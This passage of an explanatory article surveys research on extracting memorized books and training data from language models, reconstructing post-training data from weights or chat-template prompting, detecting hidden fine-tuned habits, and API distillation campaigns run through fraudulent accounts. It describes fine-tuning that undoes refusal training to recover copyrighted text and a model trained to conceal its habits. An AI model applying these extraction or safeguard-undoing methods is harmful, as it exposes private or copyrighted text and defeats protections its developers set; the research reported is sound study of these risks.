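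For books, the team compared older titles with recent ones by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's 2025 novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" from the new novel because those were certainly in the training data. They used the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining suffix in the new book as the threshold, and counted suffixes in the old book as memorized if their probability was higher.

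These thresholds were very low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but much of that text would never appear in practice. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per suffix, a user could extract 12.3% of the book.

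Cooper and colleagues therefore propose to call a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison and someone could extract it in a realistic number of attempts. Published weights make the first condition much easier to test, because sampling could never measure a probability of 10⁻²¹. But having the weights doesn't help anyone recover a passage that improbable unless they already have its text.

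### Does fine-tuning bring books back?

The sharpest disagreement is about models trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) claim that fine-tuning can undo this training and make models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels made models reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. The longest unbroken match was more than 460 words.

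The 85–90% figure counts much shorter matches. The team divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and generated 100 versions from every summary. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within a match of at least five words in any version, after removing phrases that also appeared in the summary.

Cooper (2026) called this measurement invalid in a September reply, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the book studies above, argues that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. Researchers usually require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied characters, events and distinctive words in their original order, so a capable model might reassemble a short phrase from the book without having memorized it.

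Cooper points to an experiment in which Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on artificial stories instead of real novels. Liu's team described the resulting extraction as close to zero, but the model scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no version contained a match of more than 20 words with its own excerpt.

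Liu and colleagues address some of this criticism in the revised paper. They compared the fine-tuned models' output with unrelated books and found an average coverage of 11.1%. Models trained on one author and tested on others averaged 48.5%, so chance alone does not explain the result. They also found almost no correlation between the length of the longest match and how closely a summary resembled its excerpt. But the comparison with unrelated books does not test Cooper's main objection, because the models were given no summaries of those books. A better test, which Liu and colleagues have not reported, would use summaries of novels published after the models' training ended.

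Their revised paper also breaks down the coverage by match length. In the tests across authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 words or more. Multiplying 5.6% by the average coverage suggests that the long matches made up about 3% of a typical book. The share varied widely between books. In the GPT-4o test, matches of more than 50 words made up 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

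Cooper accepts that the long matches are genuine and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text. The evidence therefore supports saying that fine-tuning can bring back long passages, and sometimes much of a book, but not using 85–90% as a measure of how much text the models had memorized.

Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B provides some of the clearest evidence that post-training can hide memorized text without removing it. Meta published both the base and post-trained versions, so Liu and colleagues could compare them on the same books. The base model produced an unbroken match of up to 2,680 words. Post-training cut the five-word coverage from as much as 92% to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The coverage figures have the weaknesses that Cooper describes, but a match of 2,680 words is far too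 long to be a coincidence. When a developer publishes the base model, outsiders can test it directly, without fine-tuning.

### What recovered text is good for

A language model is a poor source for a book that is on sale or in a library. Recovering *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $120, many times the price of a paperback. The attempt with Gemini cost $2.44 but left out nearly a quarter of the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text for the fine-tuning study cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. The output was scattered fragments that nobody could put in order without a copy of the original. Even after extracting a whole novel from Llama, Cooper and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

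Readers who do not have the original also cannot tell where the copy differs from it. When Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote fluent scenes with the novel's characters and events, but none of the text matched the book closely enough to count as extraction.

The same problems make extraction a bad way to rebuild a training set. The texts that can be extracted most reliably are famous ones that a developer could get elsewhere. The weights don't contain most of the rest word for word, although training on other text might have a similar effect.

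Recovered passages can be more useful as evidence of what a company trained on. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text, one of them used for Olmo 3, for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only 13% had none when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Of the 81 books, 80 were in at least one of two pirated collections. This suggests that some developers trained on complete pirated books, but the passages could also have come from web pages that the search didn't cover. Long matches may also matter to courts deciding whether a model's weights contain a copy of a book in the legal sense.

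The weights may be the only place to get private or unpublished text, and even one sentence from a medical record can do harm. A few sentences from a novel, by contrast, are unlikely to replace the book. Private text is less likely to be memorized because it is less likely to appear in the training data hundreds of times, though an email signature or a leaked document can still turn up in many places.

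A shorter match may be enough to prove that a model memorized a private detail. A model can often predict ten words of Wikipedia without having memorized them, but it has only about a one in 10 billion chance of guessing a random ten-digit number it has not memorized. If the model gives the correct number a probability of 1%, the number was almost certainly in its training data or its prompt.

*Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can get training text out of open-weight models without knowing beforehand what it contains. The team confirmed the matches by searching public collections of training data. An outsider could not check an unpublished letter this way, and might be unable to tell a real letter from one the model made up.

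The person who wrote the letter has the original, so they can use the weights to compute q for each part and compare the results with those for similar letters that were never online. A high probability would be good evidence that the letter was in the training data, but a low one would not show that it was absent, because most training text leaves no trace that this test can detect. Morris and colleagues predict that, with models trained on so much data, it is rarely possible to judge reliably whether an average document was included.

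## Can useful training data be reconstructed when the original text cannot?

An outsider who wants to train a similar model does not need the original text if other text has the same effect in training. Post-training data is a more likely target than pretraining data, because it is small and expensive to make, and developers seldom publish it. For example, DeepSeek published the weights of R1 and its base model, but not the examples used to train the base model into R1.

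OLMo 2, an earlier family of models from Ai2, shows how small this data can be. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, put its pretraining text at 22.4 terabytes. Supervised fine-tuning, on prompts paired with answers, then used 939,000 examples containing about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 5 gigabytes. Later training used 378,000 pairs of better and worse answers and 29,900 problems for reinforcement learning. Paying people to write the 939,000 examples would cost about $3.1 million, at five minutes each and $40 an hour.

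A model can also memorize a larger share of a dataset this small. At the storage limit of 3.6 bits per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 could hold about 5.9 gigabytes, which is a tiny fraction of its pretraining text but slightly more than its supervised fine-tuning data. The model needs most of that capacity for other things, so it probably does not hold every fine-tuning example.

### Finding public text with the same effect

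*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that searches a large pool of public text for documents that would have moved the model's weights in the same direction as its training did. It does not try to recover the original examples.

SELECT needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and starts by subtracting one set from the other:

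d = θ₁ − θ₀

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's parameters and θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's. The difference d lists how far fine-tuning moved each parameter.

The documents in the pool then need labels, which SELECT assigns using the fine-tuned model. If that model sorts news articles by topic, the labels are topics, and a Wikipedia passage about a football club might be labelled "sport". For a model that predicts text, the next token serves as the label.

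SELECT then works out how training on each document x would push the base model's weights. This push is g(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ₀), where ℓ is the loss on that document. The aim is to find a set of documents B with a high value of

Σ g(x) · d, summed over the documents x in B

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of g(x) and d and adds up the results. The total is large when training on the documents would move the weights in a similar direction to fine-tuning.

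Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores works badly because they tend to resemble one another. Suppose a model has only two parameters and fine-tuning raised both equally, so d = (1, 1). Documents A and B each push the weights by (3, 1), and document C pushes them by (0, 2), so their scores are 4, 4 and 2. Together, A and B push by (6, 2), mostly along the first parameter, while A and C push by (3, 3), the same direction as d. The formula alone would still rank A and B higher, so the selection must account for the direction of the combined push as well as its size. SELECT therefore adds documents one at a time and keeps a running total of their gradients.

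Two shortcuts make this computation practical. SELECT computes gradients only for the model's last layer, and it compresses each one to 4,096 numbers, which roughly preserves their dot products. A document's gradient also changes as the weights change during training, but the checkpoints from partway through are missing. SELECT imitates them by averaging θ₀ and θ₁ in different proportions, then adds up the scores across them.

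### How well SELECT worked

In the main test, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) on 10,000 examples of a classification task. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The team trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the chosen passages and measured its accuracy on the original task.

| Task | Random passages | SELECT | True data | Share of the gap closed |
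|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% | 64% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 41% |
| IMDB (positive or negative review) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 33% |

The fine-tuned model also labeled the random passages, so the 65.6% on AG News shows what copying its labels could achieve alone. The other 14 points came from the weight difference. Ranking documents by their individual scores gave 48.0%, well below random selection. The IMDB result is weaker evidence than it looks, since guessing would be right half the time.

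The pool has to contain suitable text. When it consisted of film reviews, accuracy on AG News was only 36.3%. The team also used a separate set of labelled examples to pick the best version of each retrained model. An outsider might not have such a set, so the reported accuracies may be somewhat too high, although the results for random selection also relied on it.

A second test used Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned to predict ordinary text. Morris and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The 3-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 3.3 when trained on random text, 2.3 when trained on text chosen by SELECT, and 2.0 when trained on the true data.

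The advantage was less clear for the 1-billion-parameter model. SELECT reached 2.61, while choosing the text that was easiest to predict gave 2.63. SELECT's choices were better to train on than random ones, but hardly any closer to the true data in vocabulary or meaning. It is hard to tell how much the pool differed from the true data to begin with, because the paper says the true data was web pages in one place and Wikipedia passages in another.

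These experiments were much smaller in scale than current post-training. No model had more than 3 billion parameters, and the team cut every text to 64 tokens, which is two or three sentences. A reasoning model's worked solution can run to thousands of tokens.

Three of the same researchers later tested a related method on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) gave a model the beginning of a text and used reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resembled the real one. Text from the training data was easier to reconstruct than other text. Given one scientific paper from Olmo 3's training data and one from outside it, the method correctly identified the training paper about 92% of the time. But the outside papers were all newer, which may have made them easier to spot.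 On a Wikipedia test designed to reduce such clues, the method scored 61% with a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

The reconstructions were also far from complete, as Olmo 3's continuations contained on average about 5% of the short word sequences in the true text. Yin and colleagues' method required the candidate texts in advance, so it could help an outsider search a pool of texts for likely training data but could not supply text missing from the pool.

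### Getting a model to write its own training examples

Barbero and colleagues used a more direct method that needs only the post-trained model. Chat models receive conversations in a fixed format called a chat template, with markers that show where each turn begins. Developers usually introduce these markers during post-training, so a model associates them with post-training data.

The team prompted OLMo 2 13B a million times with only the start of the template, up to the marker that opens the user's turn. With no user message to answer, the model wrote one itself, often followed by an answer. Customers of a commercial API normally cannot do this, because the provider adds the template to every request. Xu and colleagues had used the same method in 2024 to create training data, and suspected that some of it came from the model's training set.

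Barbero and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing each output with all of OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning examples. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They measured similarity by the dot product of two lists, which is at most 1 because each list, treated as an arrow, has length 1. After reading samples at various scores, they counted anything above 0.95 as memorized.

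The usual alternative counts the characters that someone would have to change to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes / length of the longer text

Character matching can miss obvious matches. OLMo 2 reproduced one arithmetic problem with the same figures and answer but different wrong options. The embedding score was 0.986, while the character score was 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The model also repeated a question about loan interest without the multiple-choice options or the working, and the character score was 0.43. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of what they recovered.

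However, many outputs were not close copies. In a sample of 1,000, the average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.892, compared with 0.857 when the model started from an ordinary start-of-text marker. The main results also lack a comparison with similar examples that were not in the training data, which Cooper and colleagues recommend when testing for memorization. Some matches may be standard exercises that any model trained on mathematics would produce.

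Recovering the exact text matters less to someone who only wants useful data. Barbero and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to filter the outputs and kept about 930,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model twice, once on the original data and once on the recovered data.

| Test | Original data | Recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61% | 61% |
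| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 21% | 17% |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 59% | 59% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66% | 50% |

Across all eight tests in the study, the averages were 50.9% and 49.7%. The large drop in following instructions suggests that the outputs included too few instruction-following examples. The study does not give the base model's scores, so the table does not show how much fine-tuning on either dataset improved the model.

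The recovered examples came to about 850 million tokens. At Kimi K3's usual output price of $15 per million tokens, generating that much text would cost about $12,750 before filtering, and a 13-billion-parameter model would be much cheaper to run. Writing a similar number of examples by hand would cost more than 200 times as much.

Recovering data from reinforcement learning is more surprising, because this training rewards a model for its answers and does not directly teach it to predict the questions. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 outputs from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, and some of the outputs contained training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵ during reinforcement learning. Even at 10⁻⁵, it would take about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating a particular question.

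The cause is uncertain. Supervised fine-tuning also usually leaves the question out of the loss. The team suggests that, in that case, weight updates that make an answer more likely may incidentally make its question more likely. This happens when the gradients for the question and the answer point in similar directions.

The team also tested whether recovered problems could replace the originals in reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 57,000 mathematics problems, had it generate 100,000 new ones, and used Gemini 2.5 to remove those that were incomplete or wrong. Training the base model on 57,000 of the remaining problems instead of the originals gave comparable scores on four mathematics tests.

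### Estimating the mixture of sources

A developer may also want to know how much of each kind of data went into a model. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate these proportions from the weights. Their method uses the same difference between checkpoints as SELECT, but needs labelled samples from each possible source.

Like SELECT, WARP averages the base and fine-tuned weights in different proportions, creating 15 artificial checkpoints on a straight line between the two models. At each checkpoint, it measures how strongly each sample would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, then averages the results by source. These averages should be higher for sources that made up more of the training data. A simple formula or a small neural network then uses them to estimate each source's share of the data. The network must first be trained on other fine-tuned models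 whose mixtures are known.

The researchers tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 small, two models with just over 100 million parameters each. They fine-tuned each model on 40 mixtures from each of four text collections, with 5,000 examples per mixture. The "sources" were categories within a collection, such as news topics or star ratings. The table gives the average error in each source's share, in percentage points.

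| Method | BERT | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Checking samples one at a time | 6.3 | 14.1 |
| WARP with the simple formula | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| WARP with a trained network | 4.6 | 10.4 |

The second row comes from a simpler method, which measures how much fine-tuning reduced the loss on each sample. It beat WARP's simple formula on BERT. The trained network did best on average, but it did poorly when there were many sources. On a collection with ten categories, its error for GPT-2 was 6.3 points, barely better than the 6.9 points from guessing equal shares. Commercial training mixtures can have dozens of sources.

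Using real checkpoints from the middle of training raised the trained network's errors to 7.4 points for BERT and 12.1 for GPT-2, perhaps because real training follows a noisier path than a straight line. Keeping intermediate checkpoints private therefore gives a developer little protection against this method.

### Would these methods work on the largest models?

Kimi K3 has more than 900 times as many parameters as the largest model in the SELECT experiments, but computing cost would probably not be the main obstacle to applying SELECT at that scale. Running 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each through a model of Kimi K2's size takes about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $1,400 at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. SELECT would have to repeat this for each artificial checkpoint.

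A bigger problem is that the weight difference may become much harder to interpret. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 10,000 short texts involves one kind of training. Large developers use several kinds in turn, sometimes with more computation than the base model took, as with Cursor's Composer 2. The direction in which a document would push the base model's weights may be a poor guide to where they end up after such long training. Huang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about WARP, since a straight line between two checkpoints may poorly approximate a path through several training stages.

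Much of today's post-training data also includes more than text. A mathematics problem with a short answer is easy to grade, but a programming task needs a working environment and tests. An outsider with a perfect copy of the task description would still have to build the environment and tests.

Prompting a model with its chat template seems more likely to work at large scale, because it doesn't depend on the weight difference and larger models generally memorize more. Outsiders could not measure how closely the outputs matched Kimi K3's unpublished data, but they could train a model on the outputs and test it. Evidence from smaller models makes it plausible that prompting would produce useful data for ordinary instructions and mathematics. No comparable experiment covers the long software tasks that developers now train their agents on.

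### What withholding the base model would change

Publishing both checkpoints lets outsiders isolate what changed between them, and this already works to some extent on models much larger than those in the SELECT study. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 odd habits and then to hide them. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The team ran the original and altered models on unrelated web text and looked for tokens that the altered model consistently favoured. "Chocolate" was near the top of the list, and the leading tokens pointed to at least a third of the habits. However, the method reveals only topics and does not produce examples that anyone could train on.

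*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that differences in the models' activations also carry traces of the fine-tuning topic. Kocher and colleagues found that those traces became harder to read when the fine-tuning data included ordinary pretraining text. *TRACE* (2026) compares checkpoints from before and after a developer tries to make a model forget certain passages. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, the comparison often recovered small sets of the removed passages word for word.

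If a developer published only the post-trained weights, outsiders could not directly use SELECT, WARP or *Diff Mining* on them. They could still prompt the model with its chat template. They might also be able to estimate the base model's weights if several models descended from it were public. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) shows how to calculate a hidden base model's weights from several LoRA versions of it.

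An exact copy of the base model may not be necessary. In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the weights of image models to predict which classes of picture the models had been trained on. For one architecture, subtracting the base model's weights raised accuracy from 91.1% to 96.8%. Subtracting a reference that the team learned from other fine-tuned versions, without using the base, gave 97.3%. For another architecture, subtracting the base made almost no difference. It is unclear whether the result applies to large language models.

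VentureBeat reported that Morris had turned gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released only in post-trained form, into a model that behaves much like a base model. But its weights may still differ from those of the original base, so subtracting them from the released weights could give a misleading difference.

Withholding the base model therefore makes some kinds of reconstruction harder, but it also means people can't use that model for their own post-training or for memorization tests.

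## How much can outsiders copy through an API, without the weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private still sells its model's answers, and a competitor can train on them. This is usually called distillation, where the developer's model is the teacher and the competitor's is the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the term in 2015 for a method that uses the teacher's probabilities. Most distillation today uses only the teacher's text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats distillation as a form of synthetic data.

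### Matching probabilities and copying text

Someone with the teacher's weights can run both models on the same text and push the student's whole list of probabilities towards the teacher's. At each position, the loss is

loss = −Σ P(v) · log S(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

where P(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and S(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two lists are identical.

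An API customer usually sees only x, the token that the teacher picked. The sum then shrinks to one term:

loss = −log S(x)

This is the ordinary pretraining loss, applied to text that the teacher wrote.

In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 20%. Suppose the student gives them 50% and 40%. Training raises or lowers the student's internal score for each token in proportion to the difference between the target probability and the student's. When the student learns from text, the target is 100% for whichever token the teacher wrote.

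| What the student learns from | Push on "Canberra" | Push on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's full probabilities | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| The teacher wrote "Canberra" | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| The teacher wrote "Sydney" | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| The teacher wrote something else | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Over many samples, the last three rows average out to +0.2 and −0.2, so the student can eventually learn the same thing from text. But a single sample is very noisy, and the customer pays for each one. An answer the teacher gives once in 100,000 attempts will probably never appear in the samples.

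Interconnects is nearly right that the original distillation method is impossible through an API. Some APIs return the 20 most likely tokens, which cover most of the probability at most positions, but OpenAI does not offer this for its reasoning models. Training on the teacher's text has the practical advantage of working even when teacher and student split text into different tokens.

A newer method, on-policy distillation, has the student write the answer and uses the teacher's probabilities to grade each token. The student is corrected on its own mistakes, which it would never see in text written by a better model. This requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which are easy to get with the weights and generally impossible to get through a commercial API. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes post-training as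 increasingly dependent on a version of this method with several teachers. If that continues, a competitor limited to API text will miss more than it does now.

### What DeepSeek's distilled models showed

DeepSeek gave the best-known demonstration of how much a model can learn from another model's text alone. When it released R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models. It had made these by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and had used no reinforcement learning. Roughly 600,000 of the examples contained worked reasoning, and DeepSeek had filtered out wrong answers.

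The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports these scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 83.9% |
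| Qwen 32B, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% |

These results look very different from those of Gudibande and colleagues, who found in 2023 that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style and little else. DeepSeek's student models started from much stronger base models, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematics. They also learned from complete solutions to problems with checkable answers, so they could learn how to work through problems as well as how to copy a style.

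DeepSeek concluded that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. Better reinforcement learning has since weakened that conclusion. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a version of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning outperformed a distilled version.

Distillation from open models has become routine, including among American companies. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model. Lambert writes that the Olmo team and another open project, OpenThoughts, had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often worked better.

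### Learning from a model that hides its reasoning

R1 shows its reasoning, while the leading closed models hide theirs or show a summary. Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning for fear of distillation. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of obtaining hidden reasoning from its models.

A student model can still learn a good deal from closed models' text. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on text from three commercial models and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH).

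| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Text from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Much of the improvement on GSM8K may have come from learning to write out the steps, which makes the gains less impressive. The base model's score of 0.8% suggests that it was not yet answering in the expected form, and Meta's own post-trained version scores nearly 78%, so the ability was within the base model's reach. On the harder test, the commercial models' text added only one to five points over plain answers. The student learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from full reasoning, but the summaries still helped.

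Price is a small obstacle. If each example is 5,000 tokens, a dataset as large as DeepSeek's contains 4 billion tokens. Generating it with Kimi K3, at $15 per million output tokens, would cost $60,000. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million, it would cost $200,000, and part of that would pay for reasoning the customer never sees.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on the output. In June it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects the figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation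 of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |

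Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, payment patterns and other account data, which in DeepSeek's case it traced to specific researchers. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. Within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. Many of the requests reached Claude through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

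SCSP cautions that nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts. The counts are also hard to compare with the size of a training set. MiniMax's total is about 16 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but one long programming session can contain dozens of exchanges. Some of the traffic may have been ordinary work. Moonshot researchers told Colville that they wrote much of their code with Anthropic's Claude Code (*Moonshot, Revisited*). Anthropic maintains that the volume and repetitiveness of the requests distinguish them from normal use.

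In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names StepFun and Z.ai as well as the four companies in the table, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the teacher models. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and gives them "significantly shorter AI development timelines" at lower cost.

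Parts of the advisory are questionable. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight came out after R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period. Moonshot's alleged sources include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems do not refute the general accusation, which agrees with Anthropic's account, but they are a reason to be careful with the details.

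### How China and the companies replied

Three White House officials accused Moonshot on 22 July 2026 of building Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce responded five days later in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It called the accusation baseless, pointing to the very short time between the releases of the American and Chinese models, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

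China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September US advisory by calling distillation a neutral method that developers use worldwide and accusing Washington of a double standard (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

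Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 supports the ministry's point that distillation goes both ways. But Moonshot had published K2.5, so nobody needed false accounts to use it, and the use of false accounts is Anthropic's main complaint.

Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, attributed Kimi K3's improvement to three techniques (Zhang, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim*): a training method that gets as much from 20 trillion tokens as others would from 40 trillion, a better way of handling long texts, and a change in how information passes between layers. Huang made these comments a day before the White House accusation, so they are not a denial of it, but they concern pretraining and architecture, where answers bought from Claude would help least.

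### Does distillation explain the rivals' progress?

The agencies infer from "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication" that distillation is central. But the scale of a campaign is poor evidence of how much the resulting model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which no outsider has been able to do.

Interconnects estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. That is enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since Ai2 fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have had much effect on a model as large as its own. Lambert doubts that the data was crucial for any of the three companies, because adding another model's answers to a training recipe is difficult and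 sometimes makes the model being trained worse. Anthropic's supporters might point out that he builds open models for a living and uses synthetic data himself.

MiniMax's spending also suggests that copying alone is not enough to build a competitive model. At 25,000 tokens per exchange and $15 per million tokens, all of its exchanges would have cost $4.9 million, a small fraction of the $141 million it spent on research computing in the year to September 2025. If copying were enough, the company would have had little reason to spend so much. Still, distillation may be one reason such companies stay within months of far richer American ones.

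Denain and Wu compared research budgets but could not tell whether followers get by with fewer experiments. MiniMax, whose budget best fits that idea, did run the largest of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February. Denain and Wu also mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because the web contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the catching up. On SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to 9 by November 2025. Kimi K3 later came within 5 points of Fable 5. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before the period their evidence covers, and the gap grew during the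 first year of that period. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and SCSP's figures are approximate readings from a chart. SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from copying.

### Kimi K3 as a test case

Lambert thinks that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because K3 came out only five weeks later, which left very little time to collect millions of answers, filter them and train on them. Colville reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested K3 and found signs of training on an older Claude model, but not on Fable 5. The agencies still maintain that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) confirms that one case of illicit distillation involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Someone may well have collected such data too late for it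 to make much difference to a nearly finished model.

K3 scored 32% when UK AISI and CAISI tested its ability to exploit flaws in Chrome, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much better on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little advanced hacking.

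The hypothesis is sensible, but other things could also explain the scores. Open models also lag further behind on private tests and long tasks that no filter blocks, and a company with less computing power might neglect hacking to focus on what its customers pay for. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the gap includes abilities that the public versions would refuse to use. It would be more informative to compare a blocked subject with an equally difficult one that Claude answers freely.

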